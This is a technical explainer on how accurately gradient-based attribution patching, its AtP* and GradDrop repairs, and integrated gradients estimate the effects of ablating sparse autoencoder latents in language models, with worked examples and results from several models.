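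These errors shrink quickly as the latent's contribution gets smaller. If the contribution is a tenth as long as the vector and at right angles to the rest, the gradient predicts a change of $-0.099$ along the latent's direction, and the true change is $-0.100$. The gradient still predicts twice the true rise in the rest of the vector, 0.010 instead of 0.005.

For large patches, Nanda suggests treating the normalization scale as a constant in the backward pass. In the example with the smaller latent, this predicts no rise in the rest of the vector, an error as large as the ordinary gradient's but in the opposite direction. Kramár and colleagues compared the two approaches in a toy model consisting only of normalization. Apart from some unusual cases, freezing the scale always improved the estimate when the patch turned the vector by more than 60 degrees, and often made it worse otherwise.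 Ablating one latent rarely turns the vector that far, so there is little reason to freeze the scale.

Unless the metric is a logit difference, the estimate can be far too small when the model is confident in its answer, because the final softmax saturates and its gradient is close to zero. If the answer has a probability of 0.999 and an ablation lowers its logit by 10, the probability falls by 0.96 and the log-probability by 3.1, but the estimated fall is about 0.01 for both.

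Saturation in the output softmax distorts a ranking of latents less than saturation inside the model does. The softmax shrinks the estimates of all latents that work through the answer's logit by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. But a saturated attention head shrinks only the estimates of latents that act through it, so they can rank below latents with smaller true effects.

### Error builds up after the ablated unit

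A residual-stream latent at an early layer can influence the output through dozens of these operations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested whether the curvature of a neuron's own activation function could predict the error of its estimate. They compared the activation function's second derivative with the second derivative of the metric across the whole network. Across three model families, the network-level second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large, and their correlation was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's second derivative produced errors above 750%, worse than leaving them uncorrected.

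The operation next to a unit is therefore, alone, a poor guide to the accuracy of the unit's estimate. A latent in the residual stream has no such operation, because ablating it adds a vector and all the curvature comes from later layers. A later SAE's selection rule also adds jumps, but only when a researcher estimates the effect of one latent on another, as in the graphs studied in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026).

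In an example from Zhang and Wang, GPT-2 should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". One early attention head detects that a name has occurred twice, and later heads use this information to choose the other name. This head ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by the one-pass estimate, because the estimate understates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang chose the example to illustrate a failure, so we can't tell from it how common such failures are, but it shows that a shortlist of twenty can miss a unit whose true effect is among the ten largest.

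### Cancellation between paths

An estimate can also fail when every path through the model is nearly linear, if the effects along different paths largely cancel. Modest errors on the separate paths can then be large compared with the total effect. The change to a latent reaches the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later heads and MLP blocks. Suppose an ablation changes the metric by $-1.00$ directly and by $+0.90$ indirectly, for a true effect of $-0.10$. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by a tenth, the estimate is $-1.00 + 0.99 = -0.01$, ten times too small. If it overstates the indirect part by a fifth, the estimate is $+0.08$, which has the wrong sign.

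Opposing effects are common because later parts of a model often compensate for an ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this compensation for attention heads in several models, on ordinary training text. It attributes part of the effect to LayerNorm, a common form of normalization, and part to small sets of neurons. The $(3, 4)$ example illustrates the normalization effect, since removing one contribution makes the other larger. If later parts restore 0.7 of a lost contribution, as in the measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, a 10% error in estimating that share produces a 23% error in the remaining 0.3.

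Compensation can also make the estimate too large. Nanda describes backup heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when another head fails. Their response is strongly nonlinear, so the gradient-based estimate for the original head can be large even though ablating it changes little. He considers this useful because it helps researchers notice a head they would dismiss based on the exact measurement. But a researcher who checks the estimate with one exact ablation may discard the head as a false positive.

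Kramár and colleagues tested the cancellation account on neurons in Pythia-12B by dividing the direct effect by the total effect. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. For three influential neurons whose effects the plain estimate badly underestimated, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. A ratio of 12.2 means the indirect effect cancels over 90% of the direct one, so a 9% error in the indirect part can reduce the estimate to zero. The third neuron has no direct effect, so if cancellation explains that case too, it must occur between indirect paths.

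### AtP* and its two repairs

Kramár and colleagues combined a repair for saturated attention with one for cancellation in a method they call AtP*. They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their units were MLP neurons and the parts of attention heads, each at a single token position, and the replacement values came from a contrasting prompt.

The repair for attention applies to queries and keys, the vectors a head uses to compute its scores. The score between two positions is the dot product of the current position's query and the earlier position's key. Plain attribution patching multiplies the change in a query by the metric's slope with respect to that query, and this slope is tiny if the softmax is saturated. AtP* instead computes the new attention weights exactly and applies the linear approximation only afterwards:

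$$\hat{T}_{\text{query}} = (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the vector of attention weights at that position. In the earlier example, the change in the weight would enter as $-0.79$ instead of $-0.06$.

The new weights take little compute because the queries come from one saved run and the keys from another. Replacing a key takes slightly more work because it changes one score for every later query, but the other weights at each query stay in the same proportion to each other. Repairing all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

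AtP* addresses cancellation with GradDrop, which sets the gradient through one layer's contribution to zero, recomputes every estimate, and repeats this for each layer. If the dropped layer carried the indirect effect that opposed the direct effect, the new estimate shows the direct effect. The final score is the sum of the absolute values of these estimates divided by $L-1$, where $L$ is the number of layers. The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping a unit's own layer removes its effect.

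The unit discussed earlier has a true effect of $-0.10$ and an estimate of $-0.01$. If its whole indirect effect passes through one layer of a ten-layer model, dropping that layer gives an estimate of size 1.00, dropping the unit's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other eight gives 0.01. The score is $1.08/9 = 0.12$. In a 36-layer model, the same unit would score only 0.04. GradDrop therefore helps find units that the plain estimate has missed, but its score has no sign and does not reliably measure effect size.

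GradDrop needs $L$ extra backward passes, or about half as many if the code reuses intermediate results. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so even the reduced number is about 18, a considerable addition to a method that is appealing because it needs only one backward pass.

On a prompt pair that contrasts Barcelona and Spain with Beijing and China, Kramár and colleagues found that plain attribution patching ranked many influential queries and keys in Pythia-12B far too low. Patching many of these substantially changed an attention weight, as saturation would predict. Recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement among attention units, while GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most badly underrated neurons. Finding 90% of the most influential units was much easier than finding all of them, so the remaining misses were a small minority.

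GradDrop helps less when averaging over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. For sets of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the softmax repair alone for attention units and plain attribution patching for neurons. AtP* did notably worse on one task when they inserted activations from the original prompt into the contrasting run, and they could not explain why. Their evaluation measured how quickly each method finds the most influential units, so it doesn't show how close the repaired estimates come to the true effects.

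Zhang and Wang argue that AtP* is incomplete because it corrects local nonlinearities while most of the error arises further downstream. Their evidence supports this only indirectly. The local correction that performed badly in their test used the second derivative of a neuron's activation function, which AtP* never uses, and they left AtP* out of their main comparison because it works on different units. The criticism also applies more to the softmax correction than to GradDrop, which changes gradients throughout the network. Still, it identifies a real limit, because recomputing one softmax cannot remove errors from the layers after it.

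### What carries over to residual-stream latents

GradDrop needs only the gradient at the latent's site, so it works for latents without modification. For an SAE after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, only the 14 later layers can change that gradient. A researcher would run 14 extra backward passes and, after each one, take the dot product of the gradient with each active latent's decoder direction. A residual-stream latent has no layer of its own to drop, so the correction for dropping a component's own layer is unnecessary. The other limits remain, including the loss of the effect's sign and the score's dependence on the number of layers.

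The attention repair only partly applies to latents. It takes little compute for queries and keys because they feed directly into a single head's scores, but a latent affects the queries, keys and values of every head in every later layer. For the next attention layer, a researcher can compute the changes to the queries and keys from the decoder direction, recompute the softmax, and approximate the rest linearly, though this takes a separate calculation for each active latent. In deeper layers, the latent's influence also arrives through other heads and MLP blocks, so computing the exact scores would require rerunning the model with the latent ablated.

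The same limit applies to saturated neurons. To estimate one unit's effect on another, Kramár and colleagues suggest predicting a neuron's input linearly and then applying its activation function exactly. This works for a single connection, but a latent's total effect passes through many neurons in sequence. To correct the estimate at all of them, a method has to change the slopes used throughout the backward pass or add information from second derivatives.

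Kramár and colleagues discuss SAEs but did not test either repair on them. They note that sparsity makes exact patching more practical. Some early SAEs had only 10 to 20 active latents per position for 500 neurons, which leaves 20 to 50 times fewer units to patch. On a short prompt with one such SAE, ablating every active latent may take little more compute than GradDrop's extra backward passes, and it measures the true effects, including their signs.

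## Measured accuracy on dictionary latents

To find out how often one-pass estimates go wrong, a researcher has to ablate many units exactly and compare each result with its estimate. Early comparisons of this kind used larger parts of a model than latents, and one of them found only a weak correlation. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) tested edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another component's input, in a small model that completes Python docstrings. They patched the edges with activations from a corrupted prompt and plotted the measured change in the metric against the estimate. The $R^2$ was 0.27, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the exact effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they conclude that the estimate makes an edge look about twice as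 important as it is.

The slope is weaker evidence than it seems that the estimates are too large, because scatter alone flattens a fitted line. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope for predicting exact effects from estimates, multiplied by the slope for predicting estimates from exact effects, equals $R^2$. If one slope is 0.531, the other is $0.27 / 0.531 = 0.51$. With the axes swapped, the same data would suggest that the estimates are about half as large as they should be. Because the two slopes are nearly equal, the estimates and the exact effects have almost the same spread.

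Individual edges give better evidence of overestimation. For one outlying edge, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its original value to its corrupted value. The metric followed a concave curve, steep at first and flatter later, so the initial slope overstated the total change. The other outliers they examined had the same shape. Estimates that predict sizes poorly can evidently still pick out useful units. On two of three tasks, ranking edges by these estimates recovered circuits that earlier researchers had identified better than a much slower search with exact patching did.

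### Latents in a small model

Marks and colleagues similarly compared estimated and exact effects for latents and SAE error terms in Pythia-70M. They used 30 prompts in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like". The replacement values came from a prompt whose subject was singular instead of plural, or vice versa. Each data point is one latent or error term at one token position of one prompt. The estimates were generally close to the exact effects, but sometimes too small. The main exceptions were the MLP block of the first layer and the residual stream in early layers, where integrated gradients did noticeably better.

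Nanda had the same trouble with the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small when he patched its whole output. Replacing a single latent is usually a much smaller change, but it may be a large one in Pythia's first MLP block. The dictionary for that block has only about 5 active latents at an average position, compared with 69 to 160 for the later MLP blocks, so one latent can make up a large share of the block's output. This doesn't explain the errors in the early residual stream, where the first dictionary has 59 active latents on average. The number of nonlinear operations between those latents and the model's output is a more likely cause.

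The comparison covers one grammatical task in a six-layer model and consists of scatter plots, with no correlation, average error or rate of correct signs. It still shows that near-zero estimates deserve more suspicion at early layers than at later ones.

### Single-latent ablations in four models

Guo and colleagues report the numbers that the scatter plots lack. They tested one residual-stream SAE near the middle of each of four models: GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The eleven tasks include country capitals, birthplaces, antonyms, the last letter of a word, two-digit subtraction, and sentences in which the model must choose between two names. They kept about a fifth of the 8,828 prompts for evaluation.

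For each task, they selected latents with FDFI, a statistical method for finding latents whose activations help predict the outcome. They then zeroed one latent at a time at every position except the first, holding the SAE error term fixed. The metric was the log-probability of the full answer, divided by its standard deviation within the task. For each prompt and latent, they compared the measured change in this metric with the one-pass estimate from that prompt's gradient.

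They also compared it with the prediction of a linear probe, a regression of the metric on the latent's score at the last token of the prompt, fitted across prompts with the same answer and length. The probe represents the common practice of inferring what a latent does from how its activation varies with the outcome.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in the SAE | 24,576 | 16,384 | 131,072 | 32,768 |
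| Ablations compared | 1,795 | 10,727 | 29,180 | 1,782 |
| Tasks covered | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Mean absolute error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Mean absolute error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Correlation with true effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The errors are in standard deviations of the log-probability, and all results give each task equal weight.

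The gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of the ablations that had any effect. The comparison with the probe exaggerates this success, since the probe is right less than half the time only because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that fires only earlier in the prompt. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a probe prediction at or near zero although their gradient estimate was not negligible. Even so, 91% is far above the 50% expected from guessing. However, the rate counts an ablation that barely moves the log-probability the same as one that halves the answer's probability, so it doesn't show whether the wrong signs belong to latents with large effects.

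The average errors are easier to judge as changes in probability. In the Turkey example, which comes from Gemma-2-9B, ablating the more influential latent raised the log-probability of "Turkish" by 0.14, or 0.201 standard deviations. The estimate was 0.224 standard deviations, about 11% too large. One standard deviation on that task is about 0.7 in log-probability. If the other tasks have similar standard deviations, the average error of 0.082 standard deviations on Gemma-2-9B would mean misjudging the answer's probability by about 6%.

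An error of 6% is small for a latent that doubles the probability of the answer, but it exceeds the whole effect of a latent that changes the probability by 5%. A useful baseline is to predict no change for every latent, which has an average error equal to the average size of the true effects. Guo and colleagues compare the gradient with the probe but not with this baseline. Many of the effects were probably tiny. For 146 of the 457 latent-task pairs they analysed on Gemma-2-9B, the estimated effect, averaged over prompts, was at most a thousandth of a standard deviation.

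The correlation between estimated and true effects doesn't depend on the unit. It is 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 and 0.57 on the Gemma models. Squaring the Gemma values gives roughly 0.36 and 0.32, not much higher than the 0.27 that Syed and colleagues found for edges.

The correlation can be this low even when the signs are nearly always right. Suppose five latents have true effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 3.0, and the estimates are exact except for the last, which is 0.3. Every sign is correct, but the correlation is only 0.28. The Gemma results could therefore come from a few large misses or from moderate errors across many latents, and the averages don't show which. The difference matters to anyone making a shortlist, because a few large misses would leave out some of the most important latents.

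The cause of the gap between the models is also uncertain. Size alone doesn't explain it, because the smallest model, GPT-2, and one of the two largest, Llama-3.1-8B, have the best correlations. The Gemma models share an architecture and a collection of JumpReLU SAEs. They also have far more selected latents, with 230 and 457 combinations of latent and task, so the two high correlations rest on rather few by comparison, 46 for GPT-2 and 23 for Llama-3.1-8B.

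Each estimate uses the gradient from the same prompt on which the researchers ablate the latent, so nearly all of the error must come from nonlinearity in the later layers. Another test supports this. When they ablated whole sets of selected latents at reduced strength, the gap between the estimated and measured effects shrank roughly with the square of the strength on all four models, as expected if the second-order Taylor term dominates. At full strength, interactions between the latents accounted for more than half of the gap only on Gemma-2-9B.

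### How the error grows with the size of the change

Guo and colleagues tested the estimate at several distances from the original activation by steering at the last token of the prompt, whereas an ablation tests it at only one.

The smallest steps tested were a quarter of the standard deviation of the latent's score. At this size, the predicted response had the right sign for all 380 combinations of latent and task, and the median ratio of measured to predicted response was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. These results confirm that the gradients are correct, but they provide little evidence about ablations, because such a small step changes the probability of the answer by well under a tenth of a percent.

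Steps the size of the latent's maximum activation are more informative. They changed the model's top choice for the first answer token in 2 to 22% of cases, depending on the model and how the researchers selected the latents. The predicted sign was still right for 93 to 98% of latents, and the median ratio of sizes stayed between 0.97 and 1.01. But for 4 to 24% of latents, the measured response differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted value.

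At five times the maximum activation, the share of latents with errors of more than half the prediction rose from a minority to a majority in most groups. It was 65 to 74% among latents that FDFI selected and 39 to 60% among those with the largest probe coefficients. At this distance, the FDFI latents also changed the model's top choice about twice as often, so their higher failure rate may reflect larger steps or stronger effects.

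These distances are only approximate limits for ablation. Comparing opposite steps is a lenient test, and ablating at every position except the first can make a larger total change than any steering step at one position.

### What averaging over prompts hides

Multiplying a latent's average change by its average slope omits the covariance between the two. Under zero ablation, the covariance was larger in absolute value than the product of averages for 52% of the latents on GPT-2, 34% on Gemma-2-2B, 39% on Gemma-2-9B and 17% on Llama-3.1-8B. Including the covariance reversed the sign of the average estimate for 26%, 17%, 18% and 4% of the latents, respectively. Under mean ablation, the covariance exceeded the product for a similar or slightly higher share of latents.

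These shares depend on which latents are in the sample and how they are weighted. When Guo and colleagues give each task equal weight, the GPT-2 share drops from 52% to 32%. In a separate Gemma sample, limited to latents that fire at the last token of at least a tenth of the prompts, the covariance was the larger term for only 3 to 4% of latents. This fits the explanation that the shortcut fails mainly for latents that fire rarely. The individual covariances are also noisy. Tests detected a nonzero covariance for only about an eighth of the latents on the Gemma models, compared with about half on GPT-2.

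Guo and colleagues tested the effect of averaging more directly by replacing each prompt's gradient with the average gradient of other prompts that had the same answer and length. The mean absolute error roughly doubled on GPT-2, from 0.026 to 0.054, and nearly quadrupled on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.009 to 0.032. On the Gemma models, where nonlinearity had already made the errors large, it rose only from 0.097 to 0.115 and from 0.082 to 0.091. Because these prompts are so similar to each other, gradients averaged over a more varied dataset would probably give larger errors.

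### Whether the estimates find the most influential latents

The direct test of a ranking is recall, which was eight out of ten on Anthropic's single, somewhat cherry-picked Claude 3 Sonnet prompt.

Guo and colleagues used steering to test whether the estimate ranks the latent with the largest response first, across 28 combinations of model and task. It did so in all 28 with steps of one standard deviation, in 18 with steps of one maximum activation, and in 10 with steps of five maximum activations. At one maximum activation, the estimate is therefore much less reliable at picking the most influential latent than at predicting the sign, which it nearly always gets right. Choosing a latent at random would succeed in about 3 of the 28 combinations.

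The estimate was again less accurate on the Gemma models. With responses measured per unit of displacement, it found the top latent in 8 of 18 cases on those models, compared with 8 of 10 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The candidates were latents that FDFI had already selected, so the test doesn't cover influential latents that FDFI missed.

Other experiments ablate groups of latents selected by gradient. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes GradSAE, which scores each latent by its activation times the gradient of the answer's logit, averaged over the input tokens. Up to sign, this is the one-pass estimate for zero ablation. The paper offers a proof that the score approximates the effect of ablating the latent, but the proof is a first-order Taylor expansion with no bound on the dropped terms, so it doesn't show that the approximation is accurate for any actual ablation.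 The proof also expands the output around the ablated state, while the method uses the gradient from the unmodified run, and the two gradients can give very different estimates.

Shu and colleagues tested the selection of latents on SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, and kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. In Gemma 2 9B Instruct, they set the highest-scoring latents to zero at every token and counted how often the model still gave the exact answer. They did the same for the latents with the highest average activation.

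| Latents set to zero | Exact answers left, gradient score | Exact answers left, activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 51% | 92% |
| 30 | 38% | 75% |
| About 51 | 31% | 53% |

Selecting latents by gradient and by activation gave quite different sets of about 51, which overlapped by only 18%. The same comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct also favoured the gradient. Setting one latent to zero left 66% of answers intact when the latent was selected by gradient and 89% when it was selected by activation.

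Ablating the lowest-scoring latents is a rough check for whether the estimate gives low scores to influential latents. If it often did, ablating a large group of low-scoring latents should damage the answers. The Gemma model still gave the exact answer to 98% of the questions with about 51 of these latents set to zero. However, the group contained only latents with positive scores, so it excluded latents that scored zero because of saturation and those whose estimate had the wrong sign. Exact answers are also a coarse measure, since ablating a latent can substantially lower an answer's log-probability without changing which answer the model gives.

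None of these experiments compares a latent's estimated effect with its exact effect. Even the rows for a single latent show only how many answers survived. OpenAI's 2025 steering test, which compared attribution with activation difference, has the same limitation.

The gradient can beat another selection method without finding the best latents. Guo and colleagues used the gradient on training prompts to choose sets of up to ten latents. On test prompts, these sets had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of 28 combinations of model and task, but the average advantage could be due to chance in the choice of tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets had a larger average effect, about 0.72 standard deviations compared with 0.51, so the gradient missed sets with larger effects on that model. This could be due to nonlinearity or to differences between the training and test prompts.

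### Where the evidence is missing

The evidence that the estimates are accurate is strongest for the sign of an ablation's effect, and it comes from more than 43,000 single-latent ablations in four models. The same ablations test estimates of the effect's size, which are good on two models and mediocre on the other two. For exact ablations, the evidence is weakest on how well the estimates rank latents, because the direct measurement covers only one prompt and the larger tests use steering or whole sets of latents.

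The most important gap in the evidence is at early layers, where Marks and colleagues found their largest errors. The numerical comparison covers only the middle of each model. GradSAE provides suggestive evidence at other depths. When Shu and colleagues set about half of the active latents to zero, choosing them by gradient score, 31% of exact answers survived at layer 9, 9% at layer 20 and 7% at layer 31. When they chose latents by activation, 53%, 74% and 70% survived. The gradient's advantage is thus larger at the two later layers, as expected if the estimates are more accurate when fewer operations follow. But later latents may also affect the answer more directly, which would make them easier to find by gradient even if accuracy were the same at every layer.

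How the type of SAE affects accuracy is also an open question. The four SAEs that Guo and colleagues tested differ in width, training and host model. They examined a second dictionary at the same site in three of the models, but used it to compare probes with gradients, not to measure the error of predicted ablations. Separating the effect of the dictionary from that of the model would require ablating latents from several SAEs at one layer of one model.

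The tests also cover few kinds of ablation. Guo and colleagues compared estimates with exact effects for zero ablation across nearly the whole prompt. For ablations at single positions and those using contrast values, which are common in circuit studies, the only evidence is the scatter plots from Pythia-70M. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) sets latents to zero in GPT-2 Small and compares the resulting change in logit difference with several attribution scores, including a gradient score. But those scores are for the output of a probe trained on the latents, not the model's output, so a mismatch could come from the probe even if the gradient were perfectly accurate.

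## Averaging gradients along a path with integrated gradients

The one-pass estimate for the tanh latent is close to zero at an activation of 3 because it uses only the slope there, where the curve is nearly flat. An obvious fix is to average the slopes at several activations between 3 and 0.

To see why this works, divide the ablation into $N$ equal steps. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the changes in the metric add up to the true effect. Over a short step the curve is nearly straight, and the change is close to the width of the step times a slope measured inside it. Every step has width $(r_i - f_i)/N$, which gives

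$$h(r_i) - h(f_i) \approx (r_i - f_i)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} h'(t_k),$$

where $t_k$ is a point in step $k$. As $N$ grows, the average becomes an integral, and the fundamental theorem of calculus makes the two sides equal. If only one latent moves, the averaged gradient therefore converges to that latent's true effect, however curved the path is.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to measure how much each pixel or word of an input contributes to a network's output, even where the output is saturated. Its example is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2. The slope at 2 is zero, but the average slope over the path is 0.5, and multiplying that by the change of 2 in $x$ gives the correct total of 1.

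The theorem requires the metric to change continuously along the path, as it does in an ordinary transformer. The metric may not change continuously if later layers contain JumpReLU SAEs whose error terms are frozen, because a latent in those layers can then switch on or off abruptly, and the gradients don't include the resulting jump.

### Choosing the points

In the notation used so far, the estimate in Marks and colleagues is

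$$\hat{T}_i^{\,\text{IG}} = (r_i - f_i)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha}\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{\alpha f_i + (1-\alpha) r_i}, \qquad \alpha \in \Big\{0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}\Big\},$$

with $N = 10$. An earlier version of the same paper prints the sum without the factor $1/N$, but the formula needs it. Without the factor, every estimate is ten times too large. The ranking stays the same, but a fixed cut-off lets in far more latents.

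For zero ablation of the tanh latent, these ten points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The slope falls from 1 at the first point to 0.018 at the last. Its average is 0.381, which gives an estimate of $-1.143$, compared with a true effect of $-0.995$. The estimate is 15% too large because the points include the steep end of the path, at zero, and leave out the flat end, at 3.

The sum in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) instead includes the original state and omits the fully replaced one. Li and Subramani cite this method but print the version that includes the replaced state. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses neither end, measuring each slope at the midpoint of its step. The table gives the estimates for the tanh latent under all three rules.

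| Number of points | Includes the ablated end | Includes the original end | Midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.000 | −0.030 | −0.542 |
| 3 | −1.491 | −0.500 | −0.994 |
| 5 | −1.292 | −0.697 | −0.995 |
| 10 | −1.143 | −0.846 | −0.995 |

The midpoint rule takes no more passes than the other rules. On a smooth curve, doubling the number of points roughly halves the error of a one-sided rule and cuts the midpoint rule's error to about a quarter. Three midpoints are more accurate here than ten points under either other rule. A single midpoint gives the exact effect of $-2$ for the curve $3f - f^2$ at an activation of 2, where the one-pass estimate has the wrong sign.

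The midpoint rule loses this advantage at a sharp corner. For $\text{ReLU}(f-2)$ at an activation of 3, both the midpoint rule and the rule that Marks and colleagues print place three of their ten points above the threshold, so both give an estimate of $-0.9$, compared with a true effect of $-1$. At an activation of 2.1, both rules place all ten points below the threshold and give zero, although the true effect is $-0.1$. These errors are small because, for a function with one corner, the estimate can miss at most about one step's worth of change.

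### Why latents have to share a path

The guarantee for a single latent has little practical value, because moving one latent through ten points takes ten forward and ten backward passes, while ablating it exactly takes one forward pass. Integrated gradients save compute only when many latents share the same passes.

Latents at the same site can share the same $N$ passes, because none of them affects another there. Marks and colleagues count $N$ passes for any number of latents that don't depend on each other, and Hanna and colleagues describe the procedure in the same way. This count implies that each run changes all the latents at a site together, at every token position. The formula alone doesn't show this, because it would be the same if each latent changed while the others stayed fixed.

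Integrated gradients has to be run separately for each layer, because a latent and one downstream of it cannot share a path. Suppose a latent $u$ at layer 5 affects the metric $m$ only through a latent $d$ at layer 10, with $d = u$ and $m = d$. If a run sets both latents to intermediate values, it overwrites $d$, so changing $u$ no longer changes $m$. The gradient for $u$ is then zero at every point on the path, although ablating $u$ from 1 to 0 changes $m$ by $-1$.

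With one residual-stream SAE after each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, ten points per layer require 260 forward and backward passes for each example. Marks and colleagues also use SAEs on that model's attention and MLP outputs, which raises the number to 780. Runs for later layers can start from saved activations, which cuts the computation by about half. Even without that reduction, 260 passes are far fewer than the 10,700 or more that exact ablation would take, though far more than attribution patching needs.

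Miller and colleagues' software for finding circuits contains a shortcut that moves all layers at once. It blends each unit's current value with its replacement value, instead of fixing the unit at a blend of its two saved values. This weakens the connection from $u$ to $d$ but doesn't cut it. If the shortcut keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the current value and the replacement value is zero, $d$ becomes $\alpha u$, so the slope for $u$ is $\alpha$. This slope averages 0.5, which halves the estimate to $-0.5$. Hanna and colleagues tested the shortcut on connections between larger components and found that it did worse than their own method on five of six tasks.

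### What changes when latents move together

When several latents move along one straight path, the chain rule splits each small change in the metric into one part per latent. The part for latent $i$ is its slope times its own small movement. Adding up these parts over the whole path gives

$$\sum_i (r_i - f_i) \times \big(\text{average slope for latent } i\big) = m(\text{all replaced}) - m(\text{prompt}).$$

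Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. If the SAE error term also changes along the path, the sum includes its contribution. Each latent's estimate is a share of the joint effect, and using more points along the path does not turn it into the effect of ablating that latent alone. Four small examples, with each latent set to zero and the integrals computed exactly, show how much these quantities can differ.

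| Metric | Activations | Effect of each ablation alone | Effect of both | One-pass estimates | Joint-path estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 f_2$ | 1 and 1 | −1, −1 | −1 | −1, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| $1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)$ | 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| $\tanh(f_1+f_2)$ | 1.5 and 1.5 | −0.09, −0.09 | −0.995 | −0.015, −0.015 | −0.498, −0.498 |
| $\min(f_1,f_2)$ | 1 and 3 | −1, −1 | −1 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |

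When both activations are 1, ablating either latent reduces the product $f_1 f_2$ from 1 to 0, but leaves $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ at 1, as in an OR gate. The joint path gives each latent the same score in both cases. Along this path, both latents have the same value $t$, which falls from 1 to 0. The slope for $f_1$ is $f_2 = t$ for the product and $1 - f_2 = 1 - t$ for the OR gate, and both slopes average 0.5. The one-pass estimate is exact in both cases because the metric is linear in each latent when the other is held fixed.

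The ten points printed by Marks and colleagues are on average closer to the ablated end of the path, so they would give $-0.45$ for each latent in the product and $-0.55$ for each latent in the OR gate. Using the midpoints of ten equal intervals gives $-0.5$ in both cases.

In the tanh case, the function is saturated and the two latents are redundant. Removing one leaves the function near its ceiling, so the true effect of a single ablation is only $-0.09$. The one-pass estimate is a sixth of the true size, and the joint-path estimate is more than five times the true size. Averaging along a joint path can therefore replace an underestimate with an overestimate when a shared nonlinearity saturates.

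Sundararajan and colleagues use the minimum to compare attribution methods. They say that integrated gradients attribute the whole change to the "critical variable", the smaller of the two, while a competing method splits it equally. They call the choice between the two somewhat subjective. It matters more for ablations, because setting $f_2$ to zero would by itself lower the metric by 1, but integrating along the joint path attributes none of the change to $f_2$. Integrating along a path that changed only $f_2$ would capture the effect, which begins once $f_2$ falls below 1.

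For gently curved metrics, the joint path gives each latent its single-ablation effect plus half the sum of its interactions with the other moving latents. The interaction between two latents is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of their separate effects. It is $+1$ in the product, which turns $-1$ into $-0.5$, and $-1$ in the OR gate, which turns 0 into $-0.5$. When dozens of latents move at once, many small interactions can outweigh the curvature the method was meant to handle. But Marks and colleagues found that integrated gradients came closer than one-pass estimates to exact single ablations at the early layers of Pythia-70M, so interactions did not outweigh the gain there.

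The appropriate score depends on the intervention a researcher plans. If she will ablate one latent and keep the rest of the model intact, she needs the single effect, and a score of $-0.5$ for a redundant latent is a false positive. If she will ablate many latents together, the single effects can be misleading. For example, Marks and colleagues removed 55 latents from a classifier that guesses professions from biographies, to stop it from relying on gender. A search by single effects could miss two latents that carry the same information about gender, while a joint path gives both of them credit. The joint path still differs slightly from the planned ablation, because it moves every latent at the site, including those she intends to keep.

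Similar reasoning applies to a circuit, which has to work while everything outside it is ablated. Leaving out both latents of the OR gate loses the behaviour, so a method for building circuits should give them some credit. Integrating along the joint path also keeps both latents of the product if the cut-off is low enough. But with a product of five latents, it gives each one only $-0.2$, although ablating any one of them loses the whole effect.

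Sundararajan and colleagues give a mathematical argument for treating the straight joint path as the natural choice. They prove that among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs with identical roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs also require scores that sum to the joint effect, a property single-ablation effects lack. In the first two rows of the table, the single effects sum to $-2$ and 0, while the joint effect is $-1$.

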